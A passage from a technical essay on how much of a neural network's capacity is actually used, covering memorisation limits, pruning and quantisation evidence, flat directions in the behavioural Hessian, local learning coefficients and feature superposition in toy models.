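All of these figures are upper limits, found by giving models more random data than they could hold, and they don't show how much of its capacity any particular model uses. One of the models that Morris and colleagues trained has 6.86 million parameters and a capacity of about 25 million bits. If someone trained it on only 1,000 random sequences, it could memorise all 704,000 bits in them and use less than 3% of that capacity. An ablation test might still find that every weight mattered, because those bits could be spread over all the weights, as seems to have happened in the wide digit classifiers.

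The ceilings are lower bounds on what the parameters could hold, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data. The weights have room for much more. Morris and colleagues used a 16-bit format for most of their models, which memorised an average of 3.51 bits per parameter. Switching to 32 bits raised this only to 3.83, so nearly all of the added precision went unused for storage.

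The argument holds only if a model's number of parameters limits what it learns before data or training time does. Data is unlikely to be the limit for a large language model. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits. Even if general knowledge of language left just one bit of information to learn from each token, the training text would contain about 500 times as much as the model could hold.

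Training time is a more serious limit, because a model with too much data may not train on each item often enough to fill its capacity. Memorising a passage helps to predict it only if it comes up again, and facts take many repetitions to store. When Allen-Zhu and Li showed each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, the capacity they measured fell from 2 bits per parameter to 1. Morris and colleagues saw a similar drop with their largest dataset, 8 million random sequences. Their standard training schedule covers a dataset of that size about 256 times, and by the end the model had memorised little more than half as much as it did on smaller datasets. They expected the total to keep rising with more training.

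The mix of training data also affects how much useful knowledge a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on useful biographies mixed with junk text, with seven junk tokens for every useful one. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3. Adding a special token before the useful text, much like labeling an encyclopedia page with its web address, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. Capacity that looks unused on a test of useful facts may therefore hold junk, or the model may have seen the facts too few times.

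Models trained on real text can also learn general patterns instead of memorising. In experiments on web text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised individual passages until the dataset exceeded their capacity, then began to rely on patterns that carry over to new text. Performance on unseen text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved quickly beyond it. One explanation they offer is that a model with no room left for separate passages has to share information between them. This supports the idea that capacity is scarce and that training responds to this. But memorisation of particular passages falls as the model generalises, and the experiments didn't measure how many bits of capacity the general patterns take up, so they can't show that a model trained on ordinary text is full.

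### Facts per parameter in released models

Unlike the studies that used random strings and invented biographies, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested released models. Its 1,400 factual questions span seven tiers of obscurity, from capital cities to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li distinguishes procedural skills such as reasoning, which better training can fit into fewer parameters, from facts that a model can't derive and has to store. For example, storing the exact year an institution was founded takes about nine bits, even given that the year falls between 1500 and 2025.

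In principle, dividing the bits of factual knowledge in a model by the bits it can store per parameter gives a minimum size. But if each of the 1,400 answers took nine bits, they would all fit into about 6,300 parameters at 2 bits each. The questions sample only a small part of an enormous stock of facts, and the bound is useless unless the size of that stock is known. Li therefore calibrates against 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Across these models, the share of correct answers rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation.

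Li also found that accuracy on these facts at a fixed model size rose by about 1.6 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other researchers had estimated that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If that applied to these facts, accuracy should have risen by about 15 points a year. If older models had left much of their factual storage empty, one might expect newer models of the same size to have filled it by now.

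Another possible explanation is that developers devoted the extra training to code and mathematics, which these questions don't test. The straight line also doesn't show that models use most of their storage, because it would look the same if every model left half of its storage empty.

In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026), Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found serious faults in an earlier version of the work. Contrary to the text, the code raised negative scores in each tier to zero, which inflated the scores of small models because they guess more. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has not disclosed, from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence present the lower figure as evidence that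 the method is fragile, not as a better estimate. Li's revised version counts correct answers without penalties, and its 90% prediction range still spans a factor of about three in each direction.

The trend with size and the lack of improvement over time both held up under their checks, as did a finding about mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The total number of parameters in such a model is a better predictor of how many facts it knows than the number active at once, though Benjamin and Lawrence think the comparison exaggerates the gap. Allen-Zhu and Li had found something similar in their controlled setting, where a model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time but stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary model of the same total size. Parameters that hold rarely needed facts could therefore look idle when tested with a small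 probe set.

### Longer training and compressibility

If the argument is right, longer training should make a network harder to compress. The cleanest way to test this would be to train one architecture for several lengths of time, then remove the same share of weights, or the same amount of precision, from each version.

Garg and colleagues found that pre-training a vision transformer on a larger image collection, with the architecture held fixed, roughly doubled the share of each weight matrix that the network used. The extra data may have mattered more than the extra training, but either way the less thoroughly trained network had more unused capacity.

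The ratio of training tokens to parameters roughly measures how far a language model was trained. Xu and colleagues pruned a model trained on 25 tokens per parameter, while Morris and colleagues cite a Llama 3 model trained on nearly 1,900. Pruning results from lightly trained models may well overstate how much can be removed from heavily trained ones. Su and colleagues' results suggest this, since removing a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers raised the loss by 0.48 per token even after a linear repair. But without a lightly trained version of the same model for comparison, the results don't show that long training was the cause.

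Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, tests more directly how tightly a model has packed its knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li took models that stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter and found that they lost almost no capacity when their weights were reduced from 16 bits to 8. At 4 bits, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter, although 4 bits would in principle be enough to hold 2. So a model at its measured ceiling for facts can still lose half of its stored precision with little harm, but cutting much further does serious damage. Allen-Zhu and Li used only one quantisation method, and a better one might do less damage at 4 bits.

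A network may use much of its capacity even if half its weights can be removed. The pattern of which weights are removed also carries information, up to one bit per original weight when half are removed, in addition to what the remaining weights store. Counting the removed weights therefore overstates how much stored information is lost.

The objection that compression results tolerate too much performance loss also has some force. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes the working notion of a network's effective dimension as how far one can compress it without losing too much performance, so the measure depends on how much loss is accepted. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of online notes, suspects that the same change in output reflects more damage in a stronger model. He suggests that destroying 95% of the circuits in GPT-4 might change its predictions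 only modestly, because the remaining 5% could handle most of the common tokens. This is a conjecture, but it fits the finding by Jang and colleagues that heavily pruned models lose more on science questions and arithmetic than their perplexity would suggest.

A reply in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* shows how the percentage of loss recovered can mislead. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, replacing part of it with an approximation raises the loss to 3, and removing that part raises it to 13. The approximation has "recovered" about 90% of the loss, but it has raised perplexity from about 7 to about 20.

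Low standards don't explain, however, why SparseGPT could remove 60% of the weights from two very large models while barely raising their perplexity. Anyone who holds that well-trained networks leave little unused has to argue that these models were undertrained, or that they lost some ability that perplexity doesn't measure.

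## The case that redundancy lies in directions, not in single weights

Showing that the redundancy lies in combined changes to many weights requires a way to find and count those changes. The flat direction was easy to see with the two identical neurons, but nobody can spot such combinations by eye in a network with thousands of neurons.

### Finding directions that affect no training point

Take a network with p parameters and m outputs, and a probe set of n inputs. The search has four steps.

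1. Run the network on every probe input and stack all the outputs into one long vector, which has n × m entries.
2. Differentiate each entry with respect to each parameter. The derivatives form a matrix J, the Jacobian, with n × m rows and p columns.
3. Form the matrix G = JᵀJ/n. A small parameter change δ changes the stacked outputs by about Jδ, so the average squared change per input is about ‖Jδ‖²/n, which equals δᵀGδ.
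4. Compute the eigenvectors of G. Those with an eigenvalue of zero span its null space.

Since δᵀGδ is the sum of the squared entries of Jδ, it is zero only if every entry is zero. A step in the null space therefore changes no output on any probe input, to first order. If the probe set is the whole training set, the null space consists of the directions that, to first order, change no output on any training point.

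The behavioural Hessian H equals 2G. Differentiating the behavioural loss twice gives 2JᵀJ/n, which is 2G, plus a term that multiplies second derivatives of the outputs by the differences between the changed and the original outputs. Those differences are zero at the trained parameters, so the extra term disappears. Matveev and colleagues multiply the loss by ½, which makes H equal to G without changing the directions. The Hessian of the training loss keeps a version of the extra term, because a network rarely fits all its training labels exactly.

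For a network with 152,970 parameters, G has more than 23 billion entries, so Matveev and colleagues avoid writing it out. They work with JJᵀ/n, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues, and find the leading eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying vectors by this matrix.

Mathematicians have studied the rank of J, the number of independent directions that do change the outputs, under another name. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, call it the batch functional dimension. The functional dimension is the largest value it reaches on any finite probe set. Their opening example is a network with one input, two hidden neurons and seven parameters:

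f(x) = ReLU(u·ReLU(ax + b) + v·ReLU(cx + d) + g).

If d is negative and the other six parameters are positive, the graph starts level at height g, bends upwards and then bends again. Two bend positions, two slopes and one height determine the graph, so the functional dimension is 5 and there are two flat directions. All seven parameters still affect the graph. The flat directions come from rescaling, since doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weight and bias while halving its outgoing weight leaves the graph unchanged.

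At other settings of the same network, with only c and v positive, the graph is zero up to a single bend and then rises in a straight line. Two numbers determine this graph, which leaves five flat directions. The first neuron fires only where the output is zero, so its three parameters (a, b and u) are idle. The other two flat directions are combinations of the remaining four parameters. So both the amount of redundancy and the share of it that single-weight tests could find depend on where training ends up as well as on the architecture. Grigsby and colleagues also show that two parameter settings can give the same function but have different functional dimensions.

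If we treat the network's outputs as predictions with Gaussian noise of variance 1, G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how well noisy observations could distinguish neighbouring parameter settings. To first order, observations at the probe inputs can't distinguish settings that differ only along a flat direction.

### Two weights in a row

The smallest network with a flat direction that no deletion can exploit has two weights, one after the other:

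f(x) = w₁w₂x.

Suppose training ends at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, and x² averages 1 over the probe set. The derivative of the output is 3x with respect to w₁ and 2x with respect to w₂. Each row of J is therefore (3x, 2x), and

G = [[9, 6], [6, 4]].

The eigenvector (3, 2) has eigenvalue 13, and the flat direction, (2, −3), has eigenvalue 0. Adding a tenth of (2, −3) to the weights moves them from 2 and 3 to 2.2 and 2.7, which changes their product from 6 to 5.94. A step of the same length along (3, 2), to 2.3 and 3.2, changes the product to 7.36.

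So one of the two dimensions is redundant, but deleting either weight makes the output zero for every input. The saliencies of Optimal Brain Damage correctly give a loss of 36 for either deletion. With the identical neurons, moving along the flat direction eventually made one of them removable. But here the settings with the right product lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 6, on which neither weight is ever zero. Removing a parameter would require rewriting the network as f(x) = 6x, with one weight.

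The curve also shows why flatness is only local. The direction (2, −3) is tangent to the curve at the trained weights, so a long step in that direction leaves the curve. Suppose we compress the network by keeping only the part of the weight vector that lies along (3, 2). The weights move from (2, 3) to about (2.77, 1.85), and their product falls from 6 to 5.11. This shrinks every non-zero output by 15%, even though the discarded part lies along a direction with an eigenvalue of exactly zero.

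How much the projection costs depends on where training stopped on the curve, although the function is the same everywhere on it.

| Trained weights | Product | Non-zero eigenvalue of G | Product after removing the flat part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 and 2.45 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 13 | 5.11 |
| 1 and 6 | 6 | 37 | 0.63 |

The rank of G is 1 in every row. Rescaling changes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors but not the rank, so it can change any measure of redundancy that relies on the size of the eigenvalues.

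### Where flat directions come from

Rescaling gives every hidden ReLU neuron at least one flat direction, but these directions are few compared with the number of weights. Bushnaq and colleagues identify three larger sources of flat directions, though they don't expect the list to be complete.

The activations in a layer may be linearly dependent. In the earlier example, a layer has 1,000 neurons whose activations stay within a 200-dimensional subspace. If the next layer also has 1,000 neurons, each of them can change its incoming weights in 800 independent directions without changing its output on any input in the probe set. The million weights between the two layers therefore have 800,000 flat directions, although every single weight may matter. Unlike the flat direction in the two-weight network, these stay flat at any distance, because the product of the weight change and the activations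 is zero on all those inputs. Garg and colleagues' utilised rank detects the same redundancy.

The gradients that a layer receives from the output may also be linearly dependent. Some combinations of the layer's neurons then have no first-order effect on anything later, so weight changes that alter only those combinations are flat directions.

The last source of flat directions is a group of ReLUs that fire on exactly the same inputs. While they are on, they act as a linear map, so one can mix their incoming weights with an invertible matrix and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights. A group of ten such neurons has 100 flat directions of this kind, compared with ten for unrelated neurons, which can only be rescaled individually. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, have similar flat directions by design. Bushnaq and colleagues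 point out that only the product of a head's value and output matrices affects the network. If the space between the two matrices has 64 dimensions, each head has 64² = 4,096 flat directions of this kind.

### Directions that are flat by construction

A count of flat directions can be high simply because the probe set is too small. J has n × m rows, so its rank can't exceed the number of probes times the number of outputs. The largest network in Matveev and colleagues' experiments has 152,970 parameters, and their probe set has 10,000 images with ten outputs each. At most 100,000 directions can affect these outputs to first order, so at least 52,970 are flat even in an untrained network. Many of them could still affect the outputs on other images.

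The limit matters less for language models, because each token position supplies one output for every entry in the vocabulary. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000, a probe set of 80,000 token positions raises the limit to the parameter count. But the limit is only an upper bound, and a probe set of that size could still miss most of what the model has learned.

Grigsby and colleagues note that the same bound applies to each gradient step during training, which lies in a subspace whose dimension is at most the batch functional dimension on the training set. Gradient descent doesn't move parameters along currently flat directions, so their values along those directions may be partly left over from random initialization.

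### How many directions a trained network needs

Matveev and colleagues wanted to know how many directions a network needs, since many eigenvalues are small without being zero. They choose a reference point θ_ref, such as all parameters at zero, and write the trained parameters as θ_ref plus a displacement. They keep only the part of the displacement that lies along the k leading eigenvectors of the behavioural Hessian:

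θ̂ₖ = θ_ref + Πₖ(θ* − θ_ref),

where Πₖ is the projection onto those eigenvectors. The behavioural recovery rank is the smallest k at which the rebuilt network performs to within a chosen tolerance. For the two-weight network at (2, 3), with zero as the reference point, one direction recovers 97.8% of the improvement in loss. The rank is therefore 1 if the standard is 95%. At 98%, the single non-flat direction isn't enough.

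Their main experiment controls how difficult the task is. A "teacher" network with ten inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten outputs has random weights, and "student" networks with 3 to 20 hidden neurons learn to reproduce its outputs from 2,048 examples. A student with ten hidden neurons can in principle copy the teacher exactly, so any additional neurons are surplus. Each one adds 21 parameters: ten incoming weights, a bias and ten outgoing weights.

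Up to the teacher's width, the recovery rank grew by 10.8 directions per added neuron, or about half of the new parameters. Beyond that width, it grew by only 1.7 per neuron. Matveev and colleagues had set the bend, where growth slows, at ten neurons. When they estimated it from the data instead, the best estimate was 9.5 neurons, with a 90% interval from 8.6 to 11.3. The result held on average over five teachers, and variants with different numbers of inputs and outputs or with noisy data gave bends between 9.4 and 10.9.

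They then pruned the same students in one shot, without retraining, using three methods: removing weights by size, removing weights by their Optimal Brain Damage saliencies, and removing whole neurons. With all three methods, the number of parameters that had to be kept continued to grow as the students became much wider than the teacher. Judged by pruning, a student with 20 neurons seems to use much more capacity than one with ten, but the recovery rank suggests that it uses only slightly more.

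Part of this gap arises because the remaining weights in the pruned networks were not adjusted to compensate for the removals. When Matveev and colleagues refitted the output layer by least squares after each removal, the curve for removing neurons flattened, much as the recovery rank did, but the curves for single weights still rose notably. Refitting is a large intervention, since the output layer holds about half of a student's weights, but Optimal Brain Surgeon and SparseGPT also compensate for deletions. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against deletion without compensation than against pruning in general.

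The flattening also depends on the tolerance. When the rebuilt network had to recover 98% of the improvement, the rank kept growing with width, because many directions with small but non-zero curvature then mattered. In some runs, the retained directions were not enough to reach 98%. Using the starting weights instead of zero as the reference point made the flattening less marked but still clear. Because rescaling changes the eigenvectors, as in the table above, two networks that compute the same function can have different recovery ranks.

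An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue contributes little to the reconstruction if training hardly moved the weights along it. Matveev and colleagues therefore also ranked directions by the eigenvalue times the squared displacement along the eigenvector, which is the best order as long as the quadratic approximation holds. This ranking roughly halved the recovery rank, making it lower than the count for any of the three pruning methods at every width, with or without refitting.

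The case is weaker on real images. Matveev and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 160 neurons each on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a single run per width. The recovery rank grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, with no bend. They consider this consistent with networks that still lack capacity for the task. But test accuracy was 96.7% at a width of 64 and 96.9% at 160, so the added directions barely improved accuracy. Schoots and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they deleted weights from digit classifiers, and it persisted under a measure that combines directions freely.

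The rank was still small compared with the number of parameters. Even the widest network reached 92% accuracy with no more than 12,000 directions, which is under 8% of its parameter count. However, a linear classifier also reaches about 92% on MNIST, and the rebuilt networks remained slightly less accurate than the originals with all 12,000 directions.

A low recovery rank also does not make the network smaller. Each direction is a list of p numbers, one per parameter, so storing even two directions takes more memory than storing the original weights. Matveev and colleagues leave open whether some family of directions is both efficient and has a short description.

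### Effective dimensionality and its critics

An older measure adds up the eigenvalues without a sharp cutoff. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived the effective dimensionality of a matrix with eigenvalues λᵢ:

N_eff = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z).

An eigenvalue much larger than the constant z adds almost 1 to the sum, one equal to z adds ½, and one much smaller adds almost nothing. For the Hessian of the training loss, the sum estimates how many directions the data have determined. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, which starts with a spread of plausible parameter values and uses the data to narrow it. Maddox and colleagues prove that in a linear model with k parameters and n < k data points, at least k − n directions keep their original spread, and moving along them leaves all training predictions unchanged.

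One experiment used a small classifier with 2,181 parameters, trained on 1,000 points in a plane. Moving the parameters in a random direction within the span of the 500 flattest eigenvectors, by about half the length of the whole parameter vector, left the classifier's labels the same everywhere. A step a hundred times shorter, along the three sharpest eigenvectors, substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

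With 1,000 points and one output, the rank limit alone makes more than half of the directions nearly flat on the training data. The labels of points outside the training set didn't change either, which is more informative. But outputs can change without changing the labels, and Maddox and colleagues found that the loss does rise if one moves far enough in these directions.

The larger experiments used 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Among networks wide enough to fit the training data almost perfectly, wider ones had lower effective dimensionality and lower test loss. Taken literally, this means that wider networks use fewer directions, so the unused share rises quickly with width. That would contradict the view that training fills whatever capacity is available.

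Maddox and colleagues, however, computed only about 100 eigenvalues per network. Each adds at most 1 to the total, so the total can't exceed about 100 however many directions the network uses. They argue that the remaining eigenvalues are too close to zero to matter. But in a network with a million parameters, if each remaining eigenvalue were only a thousandth of z, together they would add about 1,000, ten times the most the leading 100 could add. And since 12,000 directions weren't quite enough to restore a digit classifier, it's hard to believe that 100 are enough to sort photographs into 100 classes.

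Effective dimensionality may still rank networks correctly even if its absolute value is far too low. Maddox and colleagues found a similar decline with width in small networks where they could compute every eigenvalue. They warn that the measure changes when parameters are rescaled, and they compare only models with the same parameterisation. The CIFAR-100 figures still can't be used to count spare parameters.

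### Training in a few random directions

Instead of analysing a finished network, one can restrict training to a few directions and see whether it still succeeds. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, start from random weights w₀ and allow only changes of the form

w = w₀ + Aθ,

where A is a fixed random matrix with d columns and training adjusts only the d numbers in θ. As they increased d, the chance of reaching a given loss jumped sharply from 0 to 1. The threshold was a small fraction of the parameter count in networks of about 20,000 to 270,000 parameters, though it rose with the accuracy they demanded.

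The jump has a geometric explanation. In a space of D dimensions, two random subspaces generally meet in more than a single point only if their dimensions add up to more than D. Larsen and colleagues extend this rule to the set of low-loss parameter settings, replacing its dimension with a measure of how large the set appears from the starting point. If 1,000 random directions are enough to reach low loss in a network with 25,000 parameters, the low-loss set behaves as if it had about 24,000 dimensions. A better starting point also helps, and as few as 4 to 16 steps of ordinary training before the restriction lowered the threshold at high accuracies.

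They describe lottery tickets as the special case in which each allowed direction is a single weight. This allows a direct comparison between pruning and subspace training, and shows how restrictive pruning is. A random subspace also takes little memory to store, because a random number generator can recreate A and w₀ from its seed.

The threshold still isn't a count of the weights a network needs, because the random values in w₀ stay in place and take part in the computation. The trained network uses its full size even if only d numbers carry information from training. The figures for fine-tuning are even more extreme. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* cites earlier work in which adjusting 200 numbers was enough to bring a language model with 335 million parameters to 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a task. Most of what the model needed for the task was already there before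 fine-tuning. The paper describes the relation between the number of values adjusted and the effective dimension of the whole model as unclear.

### Measuring volume instead of curvature

Counting zero eigenvalues can also give the wrong number of free directions. If training the earlier network f(x) = w₁w₂x ends at w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the network correctly outputs zero, both derivatives are zero, so G is zero and both directions look free. But changing both weights together alters the function, so the directions are not both free at once. The behavioural loss is w₁²w₂², and the settings with zero loss form a cross made of the two axes. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed largely by Sumio Watanabe, handles such cases by measuring the volume of the region where the loss is low.

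Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings near the trained ones whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient. If the loss rises quadratically in all p directions, λ is p/2, and each direction along which the loss stays constant lowers it by ½. So 2λ acts as a parameter count, and Bushnaq and colleagues' effective parameter count approaches it as ε goes to zero.

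| Behavioural loss near the trained weights | Rank of the Hessian | Twice the learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂², an ordinary bowl | 2 | 2 |
| (w₁w₂ − 6)², at weights 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂², at weights 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last case, the coefficient gives a sensible count of one effective parameter, while the Hessian gives zero. The Hessian's rank is at most twice the coefficient, so counting zero eigenvalues can overstate how much capacity is free but can't understate it. The coefficient also stays the same under smooth changes of parameterisation, including the rescaling that altered the eigenvalues above.

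*Compressibility Measures Complexity* applies the coefficient directly to compression. Suppose one rounds every parameter to a grid. The finer the grid, the more bits each parameter takes and the less the loss rises. Comparing the volume of a grid cell with V(ε) suggests that keeping the increase below ε takes about

b = (λ/p) log₂(1/ε)

bits per parameter. A network with a small coefficient for its size should therefore tolerate coarse rounding.

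The derivation is informal on a point that matters here, because a grid cell can have a smaller volume than the low-loss region and still extend outside it. Around the curve w₁w₂ = 6, that region is a long narrow strip, and a square cell must be small enough to fit the strip's width, however long the strip is. Rounding weights separately, like deleting them separately, therefore can't make full use of a flat direction that runs diagonally.

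The experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints saved during training. For models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the researchers found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the loss increase within 0.5 per token. Over a large range of checkpoints, this number rose linearly with the estimated coefficient, and a linear fit explained 98% of the variation. The fit excluded some checkpoints outside that range. The tolerance of 0.5 is generous, since it allows perplexity to rise by about 65%, but other tolerances gave similar curves.

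In most of these models, both the coefficient and the number of levels needed rose with training. This makes their correlation weaker evidence, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training would correlate. But the results also provide the comparison across training lengths that was missing from the argument about well-trained networks, by showing that, within the range studied, more training left less precision that could be removed.

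The results for other kinds of compression were less clear. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with larger coefficients were mostly harder to compress, but the trend flattened late in training for the largest model. They also removed attention heads at random and retrained briefly. Those curves were too irregular to compare with the coefficient, so it remains unknown whether the coefficient predicts how much a model can be pruned.

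Estimating the coefficient is difficult too. The usual method moves the parameters randomly around their trained values, with a pull back towards them, and measures the average rise in loss, which is smaller when more directions are flat. One estimate for the largest Pythia model took about three and a half hours on a high-end GPU. The result depends on a temperature setting that should cancel out in theory, and the only value with a theoretical justification made the sampling unstable. *Math for AI safety* (2026) adds that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't apply directly to gradient descent.

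Some research in 2026 has tried to calculate the coefficient with less sampling. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives a formula for an upper bound, since an earlier bound was far from the known values in some cases. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, simplify the estimate by using the symmetries of a graph attention model, a network for data arranged as nodes and links. Neither method yet covers an ordinary large language model. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead measures the volume itself at a fixed tolerance, which needs only a few samples. That volume may be more relevant to compression, because a compressed model always has some finite error.

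All these measures average over inputs, so they can miss directions that matter for only a few. If a single passage in a million depends on a direction, its contribution to G is divided by a million, and the direction looks almost flat. A low count of necessary directions therefore doesn't show that the others are unused. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used curvature to separate the parts of a model's weights that support memorised text from the rest. Goodfire, the researchers' company, reports in *understanding memorization via loss curvature* that editing the weights this way reduced memorisation while preserving reasoning.

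## The case that free space means room for more features

A network in which every weight matters and few directions are flat may still have room for another feature. Elhage and colleagues studied this with a toy model, a network small enough to inspect completely. The model compresses features into fewer dimensions than there are features, then has to recover them. The number of features it stores and the amount they interfere with each other depend mostly on how often the features are active.

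### The toy model

The input is a list x of d numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W with m rows and d columns compresses the list into a hidden vector, h = Wx. Column wᵢ is the direction of feature i, because activating that feature alone moves h along wᵢ. The model then reads the features back with the same matrix, a bias b and a ReLU:

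x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training adjusts W and b to minimise Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The experimenters choose the features, their importance and their sparsity, so they know exactly what the network ought to represent, which nobody knows for a language model.

Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading of feature i is

wᵢ·h = ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ.

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. The interference is zero if wᵢ is at right angles to every other direction, but at most m directions can all be at right angles to one another.

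Without the ReLU, the best model keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, it does the same when the features are always active, but starts to store more than m as they become sparser. Given five features and two dimensions, it stores two features at right angles when the features are always active, and all five when they are sparse enough, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

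The ReLU helps because it removes negative interference. When one feature is active, an inactive feature whose direction points away from it gets a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero, the correct value. A negative bias also removes small positive interference, but it shrinks the readings of active features. Errors remain when several features are active together, but such inputs are rare when features are sparse.

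### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two independent features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the shared dimension holds h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h).

| Features | Probability | h | Readings | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
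| 0 and 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | p² | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

Keeping both features therefore gives an average loss of 2p², while keeping only the first and always reading the second as 0 gives an average loss of p. Keeping both gives a lower loss whenever p is below ½, and the relative difference is large for rare features. At p = 0.01, the loss is 0.0002 with both features and 0.01 with only the first, fifty times as much.

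This comparison slightly favors sharing, because a decoder that has lost the second feature could output its average, p, and reduce the error to p(1 − p). Sharing would then have the lower error only when p is below ⅓. But the shared readings can be improved in the same way. Both features are occasionally active when h is 0, so a small positive reading is a better estimate than 0. When both methods use their best estimates, sharing again has the lower error at every p below ½.

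A linear decoder gains nothing from sharing. The best linear decoder explains exactly half of each feature's variance, whatever p is. The two unexplained halves add up to the variance of one whole feature, which is what the network would lose by dropping one feature and guessing its average. Sparsity therefore makes sharing worthwhile only if the decoder is nonlinear.

The threshold depends on the second feature's importance. If errors on that feature count I times as much as errors on the first, the loss is (1 + I)p² when the two share a dimension and Ip when the second is dropped. A feature a tenth as important as its partner is therefore worth keeping only if p is below 1/11. Elhage and colleagues trained two-feature models over a wide range of importance and sparsity. The models either dropped the second feature, stored it in superposition or gave it the dimension to itself, with sharp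 boundaries between these outcomes.

### Feature capacity and its limit

To describe sharing among many features, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, use feature capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a dropped feature, whose direction has zero length, has a capacity of 0. Each feature in an opposite pair has ½. Three directions at 120° to each other in a plane each overlap the other two by −½, so each has a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The five directions of a pentagon have ⅖ each.

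These capacities add up to 1 for the pair and 2 for the triangle and the pentagon, which in each case is the number of dimensions. No arrangement can exceed it. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a short proof. Let F = Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ, an m × m matrix, and suppose that the directions span the whole space, so that F has an inverse. The denominator of Cᵢ is then wᵢᵀFwᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

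‖wᵢ‖⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ),

so Cᵢ is at most wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ. Adding these bounds over all features gives the trace of F⁻¹F, which is m. If the directions span fewer than m dimensions, the limit is the number they span.

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Cᵢ is also the share of feature i's variance that its reading wᵢ·h explains, so these readings can explain at most m features' worth of variance in total. Shi and colleagues show that no linear readout can exceed this total, even if it can read each feature along any direction. By this linear measure, once m features are in place, a new feature can gain capacity only by taking it from the old ones. Superposition is still useful because a nonlinear decoder can recover a rare feature well from a small fraction of a dimension.

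A layer can therefore have room for another feature even when all its capacity is allocated. An m-dimensional layer allocates all m dimensions whether it holds m features at right angles or 2m features in opposite pairs. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features, 16 to 512 dimensions and a wide range of sparsity. In each model, the features' capacities summed to approximately m, with slight shortfalls when the features were very sparse. They have verified this only in toy models.

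When the sum is less than m, the difference isn't necessarily spare. For example, two features of unit length at 45° to each other in a plane each have a capacity of ⅔. The total is 4/3, so two-thirds of a dimension seems to be unused. But a linear decoder can recover both features exactly by reading each along a direction at right angles to the other. Scherlis and colleagues offer an alternative definition that first stretches the space until the directions are evenly spread. Under that definition, the capacities of almost any matrix add up to the full number of dimensions.

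### Which features get capacity

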